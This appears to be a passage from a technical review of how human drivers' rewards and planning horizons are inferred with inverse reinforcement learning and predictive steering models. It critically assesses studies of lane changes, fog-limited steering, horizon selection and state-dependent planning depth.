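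These studies tested whether the car could influence people, which it can do even with a crude model of how they plan. For example, if a car backs away from an intersection, almost any plausible model will predict that the other driver goes first. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, also point out that people in such experiments drive in a top-down simulation, much like a video game, and don't feel motion or danger. They therefore rebuilt the 2018 driver model and tested it on recordings of real traffic.

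### Letting the model drive

Siebinga and colleagues set a harder test than the others because they let the model drive from the start of a recording to its end. Short tests can hide serious errors. If a model closes on a lorry 0.5 m/s faster than the real driver does, after five seconds it is 2.5 m too close, which is near the average error in Huang and colleagues' study. After a minute at the same rate, it would be 30 m too close and might have hit the lorry. The table shows how long each model had to drive before the test returned it to the recorded position.

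| Study | Driving | Horizon | Length of each test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | city streets without traffic | not stated | one planning cycle |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 drivers, US motorway | 5 s | 5 s |
| Sierra González and colleagues | one car, French motorway | about 10 s | about 10 s |
| Wu and colleagues | US roundabouts | whole recording | whole recording, with a known end |
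| Siebinga and colleagues | 3,279 lane changes, German motorways | 0.2 s | whole recording |

The recordings came from highD, a data set that researchers recorded with drones over six stretches of German motorway. The drivers did not know about the drones, so they had no reason to drive differently. A vehicle stays in view for 14 seconds on average. Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 cases in which a vehicle changed lanes once, to the left. They excluded changes to the right because German law requires drivers to return to a free right-hand lane, and the model's reward contains no such rule.

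The reward had four features:

- the squared difference from the driver's preferred speed, for which they used the highest speed recorded for that vehicle;
- closeness to the centre of a lane;
- closeness to the edge of the road;
- closeness to other vehicles, as a bell-shaped region of fixed size around each one.

They treated every lane change as the work of a different driver and inferred separate weights for each, using Levine and Koltun's method on sections of five video frames (0.2 seconds at 25 frames per second). They then put a simulated driver with these weights in the same starting position and let it plan over the same 0.2-second horizon.

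The conditions favoured the model. The researchers tested it in the same scene from which its weights were learned, and gave it the future paths of all the vehicles around it. They had also chosen the shapes of the features partly by checking which led to the fewest crashes and other unwanted outcomes in the first 15 recordings.

The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. In nearly all of these cases, the search seems to have reached a weight that rewarded departures from the preferred speed, where Levine and Koltun's formula is undefined. A driver in traffic spends most of the time below the highest speed they reach, so the recordings may have seemed to show a preference for driving slowly. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that requiring the speed weight to be a penalty might have prevented the failures.

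Of the 3,279 simulated drivers that remained, 1,318 (40.2%) changed lanes as the real driver had. Another 593 (18.1%) stayed in their lane, 875 (26.7%) hit another vehicle and 493 (15.0%) left the road. None of the real drivers stayed in their lane, hit another vehicle or left the road. The classification is strict, since a simulated driver that changed lanes and then crashed counts as a crash. But the successful runs are less than a quarter of the lane changes the researchers started with.

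Siebinga and colleagues also found that in successful lane changes, the simulated drivers' speed and distance varied in much the same pattern as people's, but with smaller safety margins. The time gap to the vehicle in front averaged 0.85 seconds at the lane change, compared with 1.05 seconds for real drivers. The simulated drivers were also closing in faster. At constant speeds, a typical simulated driver would have hit the vehicle in front in about two seconds, and a typical real driver in about five. The simulated drivers that stayed in lane mostly ended up tailgating, whereas people let the gap grow and shrink around a distance they prefer.

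The average distance from the recorded path could have hidden much of this. The researchers explain that a model that hits a car in the next lane may be only a short distance to the side of where the real driver was.

### What went wrong

Siebinga and colleagues mainly blame the reward features, especially the one for the region around each vehicle. Real drivers often change lanes fairly close to another car, entering its region. The model can fit this behavior only by giving the region a low weight. In the simulation, entering the region still lowers the reward, so the simulated driver stays in its own lane. Because the low weight also applies to the vehicle in front, the simulated driver then hits that vehicle from behind. Inferring the weights made a flawed feature more dangerous than it might have been with weights chosen by hand.

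They think more recordings of each driver would not solve this. They recommend features based on time to collision, which depends on relative speed as well as distance. They cite Naumann and others, who showed that the suitability of a cost function varies substantially with the driving scenario. They therefore treat a model with different features as needing its own test, but expect similar problems in other models that measure danger by distance alone.

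They also mention the horizon. One of their examples is a driver who moves into a slow, crowded left lane to pass a lorry further ahead. The move helps later, but within 0.2 seconds it only brings the car closer to other vehicles, so no plausible weights would make the model choose it.

At the average speed in the recordings, a car covers about six metres within the 0.2-second horizon. The simulated drivers could accelerate sideways by at most 1.63 m/s², so a car that starts out going straight can move only about three centimetres towards the next lane in that time. The model can therefore never compare being in one lane with being in the other. It changes lanes only if each step of a few centimetres scores better than staying put, and the lane-centre feature normally makes the first steps score worse.

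The simulated drivers could also accelerate unusually hard. No feature penalised acceleration, and the limit on forward acceleration, taken from the most extreme value in the data, was 20 m/s², enough to take a car from rest to 100 km/h in 1.4 seconds. This may have contributed to the small safety margins, although the researchers do not discuss it.

The crashes are therefore strong evidence against this combination of features, limits and horizon, but they do not show how much the horizon contributed. Huang and colleagues' better results likewise do not show that people plan five seconds ahead, because their model had time-based measures of risk, a fixed penalty for collisions and several recorded pieces per driver, and it never had to drive for longer than five seconds.

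Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that their horizon was very short and leave longer ones to future work. They took the number of steps from the earlier model, partly to keep the fitting manageable, and the length of each step from the drone video. Using every tenth frame would have made the same five steps cover two seconds, but it would have described the driving more coarsely.

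## Driving studies that estimate the horizon

A researcher can estimate the horizon, rather than fix it in advance, by fitting models with several horizons and keeping the one that fits best, or by hiding part of the road and observing how the driving changes. Steering is a good task to study first because the road ahead is a known curve and simulated fog can hide any amount of it.

### How much of the road drivers use

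Engineers have long modelled human steering with predictive controllers. In *An adaptive lateral preview driver model* (Ungoren and Peng, 2005), the modelled driver predicts the car's motion over a future window and picks the best steering action, with an adjustable weight on sideways position relative to heading. Ungoren and Peng tuned the model to three representative drivers from a group of 22 in a simulator.

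Keen and Cole (2012), in *Bias-Free Identification of a Linear Model-Predictive Steering Controller*, used a more formal method to estimate such a controller from 14 people making double lane changes in an instrumented car. They looked for the parameters that best predicted the steering angle. These estimates can be biased because steering moves the car, and the car's new position affects the steering. If a driver's hand slips and the car drifts left, the next correction partly reflects the slip, and an analyst can mistake it for the driver's normal response to that position. Keen and Cole filtered the prediction errors to avoid this bias. Their fitted controllers had small errors and could distinguish the drivers' steering strategies.

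A controller can fit a driver's steering well even if the driver makes no predictions. The driver's senses also matter, because someone who sees a distant bend poorly may steer much like someone who does not plan for it. *Identification and validation of a driver steering control model* (Nash and Cole, 2019) tested a model that includes sensory delays and noise, which most steering models leave out, on five people in a simulator.

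van der El, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling driver steering behavior in restricted-preview boundary-avoidance tasks*, controlled the view directly. Eight people drove along a winding road in a simulator in Delft while simulated gusts pushed the car off course. In half of the conditions, fog hid everything more than seven metres ahead, about half a second of driving. The speed was fixed at 50 km/h, so drivers could not respond to the fog by slowing down, as they do on real roads.

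In the Delft model, the driver picks an aim point on a smoothed version of the road ahead and steers to reduce the angle between that point and the car's heading. One parameter gives the farthest point of the road that affects the steering. With a clear view, that point was about 1.2 seconds, or 17 metres, ahead. In fog, it was 0.44 seconds ahead when people followed a painted centreline and 0.33 seconds when they kept within a lane, whose edges were harder to see. Reassuringly, the fog estimates stayed within the visible half second, although the researchers had not forced them to. The model accounted for over 95% of the variation in each person's steering.

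The fog also made people steer more, with sideways accelerations 50% to 100% higher, and they stopped smoothing out the tighter curves, so they must normally use some of the road more than half a second ahead. Because the experiment had only one fog distance, the figure of 1.2 seconds depends on the model. It agrees with a 2011 study by Brooks and others, cited by van der El and colleagues, in which drivers kept to their lane about as well as usual until visibility fell below 30 metres, or about 1.2 seconds of driving. The figure might be higher on an easier road, since the Delft road curved constantly and the gusts never stopped.

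This preview time can be much shorter than the planning horizon, because even a driver who plans over an unlimited future makes little use of distant road. Suppose the cost function from the earlier speed example applies to steering, so that it penalises sideways movement and the remaining distance from the lane centre. A driver who knows where the lane centre will be at every future step then gives a weight of 0.382 to its position one step ahead, 0.146 to its position two steps ahead, and 0.056 to its position three steps ahead. These three steps account for 94% of the total weight, so an analyst would measure a preview of about three steps even though the driver's horizon is unlimited.

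The Delft result is therefore compatible with a horizon much longer than 1.2 seconds. It is also compatible with no planning at all, since a driver can steer towards an aim point without comparing possible futures. The result covers only lane keeping, whereas the decision to overtake depends on events many seconds away.

### Choosing between two, three and four seconds

Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, estimated a horizon and a cost function together. One person followed another vehicle in a simulator, driving each of nine scenarios 30 times. Of the 270 recordings, they used 225 for training and 45 for testing. The training worked as follows:

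1. Divide the recordings into 12-second segments, and cut each segment into pieces of two, three or four seconds.
2. For each of these lengths, start every piece from the recorded position, speed and acceleration, and find the lowest-cost path under the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights until the average features of these paths match those of the recorded driving as closely as possible. The features include acceleration, speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead.
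4. Keep the length with the smallest remaining mismatch, and count how often each length wins.

The mismatch in step 4 is the gradient of the fit at the end of the search. A receding-horizon controller simulates a trip using a horizon and weights drawn at random from the distributions found in training. On the test trips, the controller's average error was 1.28 m/s in speed and 0.51 m/s² in acceleration.

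Different horizons fitted best in different segments, and the proportions varied between scenarios. Ozkan and Ma conclude that drivers have "time-varying cognitive resources". But selecting the best-fitting horizon in every segment would produce a mixture even for a driver whose horizon never changed. If all three lengths fitted equally well and the selection came down to chance, each would be selected about a third of the time.

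The criterion for choosing the winning horizon is also weak. A small gradient means only that the average features match, so the predicted path can still differ from the recorded one. For example, a path that brakes early and one that brakes late can have the same average squared acceleration. In the training segment that Ozkan and Ma plot, the weights converged for all three horizons, and all three predicted paths came close to the recorded one. When every gradient is nearly zero, the winning horizon may depend on small differences in how far each search has progressed.

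The reported errors do not settle the matter, because the results include no model with a fixed horizon. It is also unclear whether 1.28 m/s is a good result. The training data contained 25 trips by the same driver in each test scenario, so the average of those trips might have predicted the other five quite well.

### The restart problem

Horizons are also hard to compare when shorter plans return to the recorded state more often, because their errors have less time to grow. In a 12-second segment, Ozkan and Ma's two-second plans return to the recorded state six times, and their four-second plans return three times.

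If a model's acceleration is always 0.2 m/s² too high, its position is wrong by 0.1t² metres after t seconds. The average error is 0.13 metres over a two-second piece and 0.53 metres over a four-second piece. The shorter plan looks four times as accurate, although the acceleration error is the same in both. Resetting the acceleration too, as Ozkan and Ma do, probably favours short pieces even more. Their criterion compares features rather than positions, but speed and gap are among the features, so restarts affect it too.

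Despite this effect, the shortest horizon does not always fit best. Five-second windows did worse than whole scenes in Sierra González and colleagues' motorway experiment. A short window also imposes an artificial deadline, which can worsen the fit. The balance between these opposing effects may change with the traffic, so the best-fitting length could vary between scenarios even if the driver's horizon stayed the same.

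A fair comparison would restart every model at the same moments. The two-second planner could replan from its own simulated position and return to the recording every four seconds, as the four-second planner does. A replanning fit also solves the problem, because it starts every horizon from every recorded state. The simulation test described earlier, with a driver whose horizon is known, would reveal any remaining bias.

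### A depth that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues let the planning depth vary from moment to moment and compared this model with several alternatives. They used data from two tasks that resemble video games. In one, which Sang Ho Lee and others published in 2024, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake 35 other cars before running out of fuel. The score grew with the square of their speed, and 72% of attempts ended in a crash. In the other, 52 people used a keyboard to guide a pedestrian across several roads within 30 seconds.

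The method fits a separate model to each person. A classifier learns to tell the person's actions from the model's, which produces a reward function. Several policies then learn to collect this reward, each with its own number of explicit steps h and its own critic for everything later. On the highway, the depths are 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Finally, the reward and policies are frozen, and a small neural network called a router learns how much weight to give each depth in each state:

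probability of action a in state s = Σ p(h | s) πʰ(a | s)

Here πʰ is the policy with depth h, p(h | s) is its weight in state s, and the sum runs over the depths. Suppose the car is close behind a slower one, and the policy with h = 12 accelerates with probability 30% while the policy with h = 24 does so with probability 10%. If the router gives them weights of 25% and 75%, the model accelerates with probability 15%. The router can learn to favour the deeper policy in this situation and the shallower one on an open road.

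Kim and colleagues kept four of the 22 traffic scenarios and eight of the 40 shared street layouts out of training. In the table, accuracy is the share of actions in these scenarios that matched the model's most probable action. Log loss here scores the probability the model gave to the person's action, and lower is better. The outcome gap is the average difference between the model and the person in how often they overtook every car or crossed successfully.

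| Model | Highway accuracy | Highway log loss | Highway outcome gap | Crossing accuracy | Crossing outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon | 0.629 | 4.422 | 0.123 | 0.549 | 0.280 |
| One fixed depth | 0.654 | 2.681 | 0.131 | 0.610 | 0.191 |
| Mixture fixed for each attempt | 0.675 | 1.742 | 0.128 | 0.617 | 0.188 |
| Mixture varying by state | 0.718 | 1.505 | 0.119 | 0.647 | 0.178 |
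| Direct imitation | 0.794 | 0.617 | 0.141 | 0.689 | 0.190 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.146 | 0.485 | 0.514 |

Among the four models that learn a reward, the one with state-dependent depth predicted best on both tasks. The restart problem does not affect these scores, because every model starts from the same recorded state at every step.

On the highway, however, direct imitation and a simple rule based on time to collision were both much more accurate than the four reward-learning models. Their accuracy of 0.794 is still no better than always predicting "do nothing", because people did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out steps. Predicting each action with its overall frequency, regardless of the traffic, would give a log loss of about 0.77, roughly half that of the state-dependent model.

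Street crossing is a better test of accuracy, since no single action makes up more than about 41% of the held-out steps. The state-dependent model clearly beat the collision rule there, but direct imitation did better than both. Direct imitation has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the quantity that accuracy and log loss measure.

Comparing outcomes tests whether the models also behave like people over a whole attempt. The state-dependent model had the smallest gap between its success rate and people's on both tasks, but the differences between models are small on the highway. People overtook every car in only 14.6% of held-out highway attempts, so a model that never did so would have a gap of 0.146, compared with 0.119 for the state-dependent model. In the crossing task, the full-horizon model succeeded 27 percentage points more often than people did, and the state-dependent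 model only 8 points more often. This fits the idea that people plan less well than a full-horizon model assumes. However, Kim and colleagues are cautious about individual success rates because each person had only eight held-out crossings. With so few, even a model with exactly the right success rate would show an average gap of 0.122.

### Where the improvement came from

The improvement over the full-horizon model did not all come from limiting the horizon. In one highway training run that included all the variants, accuracy rose in these steps:

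| Change | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full horizon | 0.624 | 4.385 |
| Full horizon without a shaping term | 0.646 | 4.375 |
| Fixed depth of 12 steps | 0.651 | 2.692 |
| Equal mixture of the four depths | 0.688 | 1.534 |
| Mixture varying by state | 0.720 | 1.442 |

Removing the shaping term from the full-horizon model's reward raised its accuracy by 0.022, and limiting the depth to 12 steps added only 0.005 more. The fixed depth did reduce log loss considerably, so it made the model less confident in its wrong predictions. However, Kim and colleagues took the 12-step policy from the set of four, which had learned a shared reward, so the result is not a clean test of a single horizon.

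Mixing the four policies equally improved accuracy more than adding the router did. Averaging several trained models often improves predictions even when the models differ only by chance. The comparisons do not include a mixture of four policies with the same depth, which would show how much of the gain came from having different depths. The router's further gain shows that varying the mixture by state helps, whatever the four policies represent.

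Of the fixed depths tested, 12 steps fitted the training data best, but it was also the shortest, so an even shorter depth might have fitted better. The grid of candidate depths came from tests on three pilot participants, and the method cannot find a horizon outside it.

Using a limited horizon in this way also does not save computation. Training one policy and critic for each depth took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round as training the full-horizon model. The extra structure can therefore be justified only by better prediction or a better description of people.

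The different planning assumptions produced surprisingly similar rewards. On the highway, the rewards from the state-dependent and full-horizon models had an average correlation of 0.857, about the same as the correlation between two training runs of one method. In the crossing task, the correlation was about 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between runs. A high correlation across all states can still miss differences that affect the few most important decisions, such as when to overtake. Both models received the same fixed penalty for a crash, which pushed them towards similar behaviour. Kim and colleagues do not treat either reward as the person's true reward.

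### What depth means with a learned terminal value

Kim and colleagues define a policy's depth by how it was trained. When it acts, each policy is a neural network that maps the current state to action probabilities without looking ahead. If the critics were exact, an action's average rating would not depend on depth. The four policies therefore differ because of imperfect critics and randomness in training, as well as the number of rewards counted explicitly.

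On the highway, the policies differed in a sensible direction, with deeper ones accelerating less and braking more. In one run, the crash rate fell from 87% at h = 12 to 78% at h = 24. But a router that favors the deeper policies near other cars could just be identifying moments when people drive more cautiously, and that caution may come from planning further ahead or from a learned habit of braking behind slow cars.

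A horizon of several seconds also should not be taken too literally, because players of the game could see only 105 distance units ahead. A player driving at 80 units per second reaches a car moving at 30 units per second 2.1 seconds after it comes into view. Even the shortest of the four horizons is longer than this, so a player at this speed could not have planned around the particular cars they would meet in the later part of any of them.

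Kim and colleagues checked inferred depth against questionnaires. On the highway, they calculated each person's depth shift, the average depth close behind another car minus the average depth with no car in view ahead. People who scored higher on motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, tended to have larger shifts. The correlation was 0.290 (p = .048), or 0.423 (p = .003) after controlling for game score. In the crossing task, a similar measure had a correlation of −0.175 with impulsivity, which was not statistically significant, and −0.245 after the same control (p = .080).

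Kim and colleagues interpret the opposite signs as consistent with each other. On average, people shifted towards deeper policies near cars on the highway and towards shallower ones near cars when crossing, and impulsive people shifted further in the same direction as the group. This interpretation is possible, but it differs from the simple prediction that impulsive people look less far ahead.

The highway shift is also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated the training, participants' rankings correlated at only about 0.2 on average between runs, so they averaged three runs to reduce the noise. The main cause is probably that retraining changes the policies, so that a given depth stands for somewhat different behaviour in each run. The router is a less likely cause, because it recovered known rankings fairly well from simulated behaviour when the policies stayed fixed (correlations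 of 0.72 to 0.84). The researchers also varied how long they trained the router. The correlation with impulsivity remained significant from 400 to 2,000 steps after controlling for game score, but without that control it was significant only in the reported fit.

In the crossing task, more anxious people showed less variation in inferred depth (correlation of −0.295, p = .033), but the correlation was no longer significant after controlling for game score. Simulations in which depth did not depend on the state produced a correlation of similar size, so differences in how often people used each depth overall could explain the result.

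### Other limits on how drivers think

A driver may fail to overtake for reasons unrelated to the horizon, such as limited strategic reasoning. In one common scheme, the simplest drivers ignore how others will respond to them, drivers at the next level plan as if others were of the simplest kind, and so on. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning human rewards by inferring their latent intelligence levels in multi-agent games*, infer such a limit from demonstrations and apply their approach to driving data. Kim and colleagues point out that the limit stays constant within each trajectory, which Tian and colleagues also identify as a weakness.

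Suppose a driver is stuck behind a lorry, and a car in the next lane would slow down to let them in. If the driver expects that car to hold its speed, they will stay behind the lorry however far ahead they plan. Fitting a model that varies only the horizon could then give an estimate that is too short. Observing the driver beside an empty lane would distinguish the two explanations, because a driver who had misjudged the other car would pull out, while one with a short horizon would still stay behind the lorry.

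Limited attention is another possibility. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), the modelled driver notices only some of the objects in a scene and plans optimally as if the others did not exist. What the driver notices depends on how useful each set of objects is for planning, the effort of tracking more objects, and personal biases. For example, someone from a warm region might tend to ignore ice.

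Banerjee and colleagues first tested whether they could recover these biases from 1,000 simulated drivers on small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Biases about parked cars were harder to recover than biases about ice and cones, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias.

The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning to a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice, letting the method adjust the amount of noise, a bonus for driving on ice and the discount factor. The fitted driver still behaved more randomly than the original, and it mostly drove on one of two ice patches that the original had used about equally. The researchers had looked for a scenario in which the standard method would fail, so the result shows that it can fail, but not how often. They tested only discounting, not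 a cut-off horizon.

In a larger test, the researchers recovered biases from simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using about 12 minutes of driving from each driver. They assumed that the reward was known, and each driver chose what to notice only once, at the start of a scene. The researchers have not yet validated the method on recordings of people.

Inattention and a short horizon should be distinguishable in principle. A driver with a five-second horizon takes account of every hazard within five seconds and ignores those further away, whereas an inattentive driver may miss a parked car two seconds ahead while preparing for a junction twenty seconds away. But a flexible model of one limit can easily fit behaviour caused by another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people who merely choose more randomly near other vehicles could appear to change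 their planning depth there.

None of these studies fits horizon, attention and strategic reasoning to the same recordings. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their measure by changing people's foresight experimentally, for example through time pressure. Restricting the driver's view, as proposed earlier, could serve the same purpose if the speed is fixed, as it was in Delft. A valid measure of planning depth should fall when people see less of the road, and retraining the model should not change which people show that fall.
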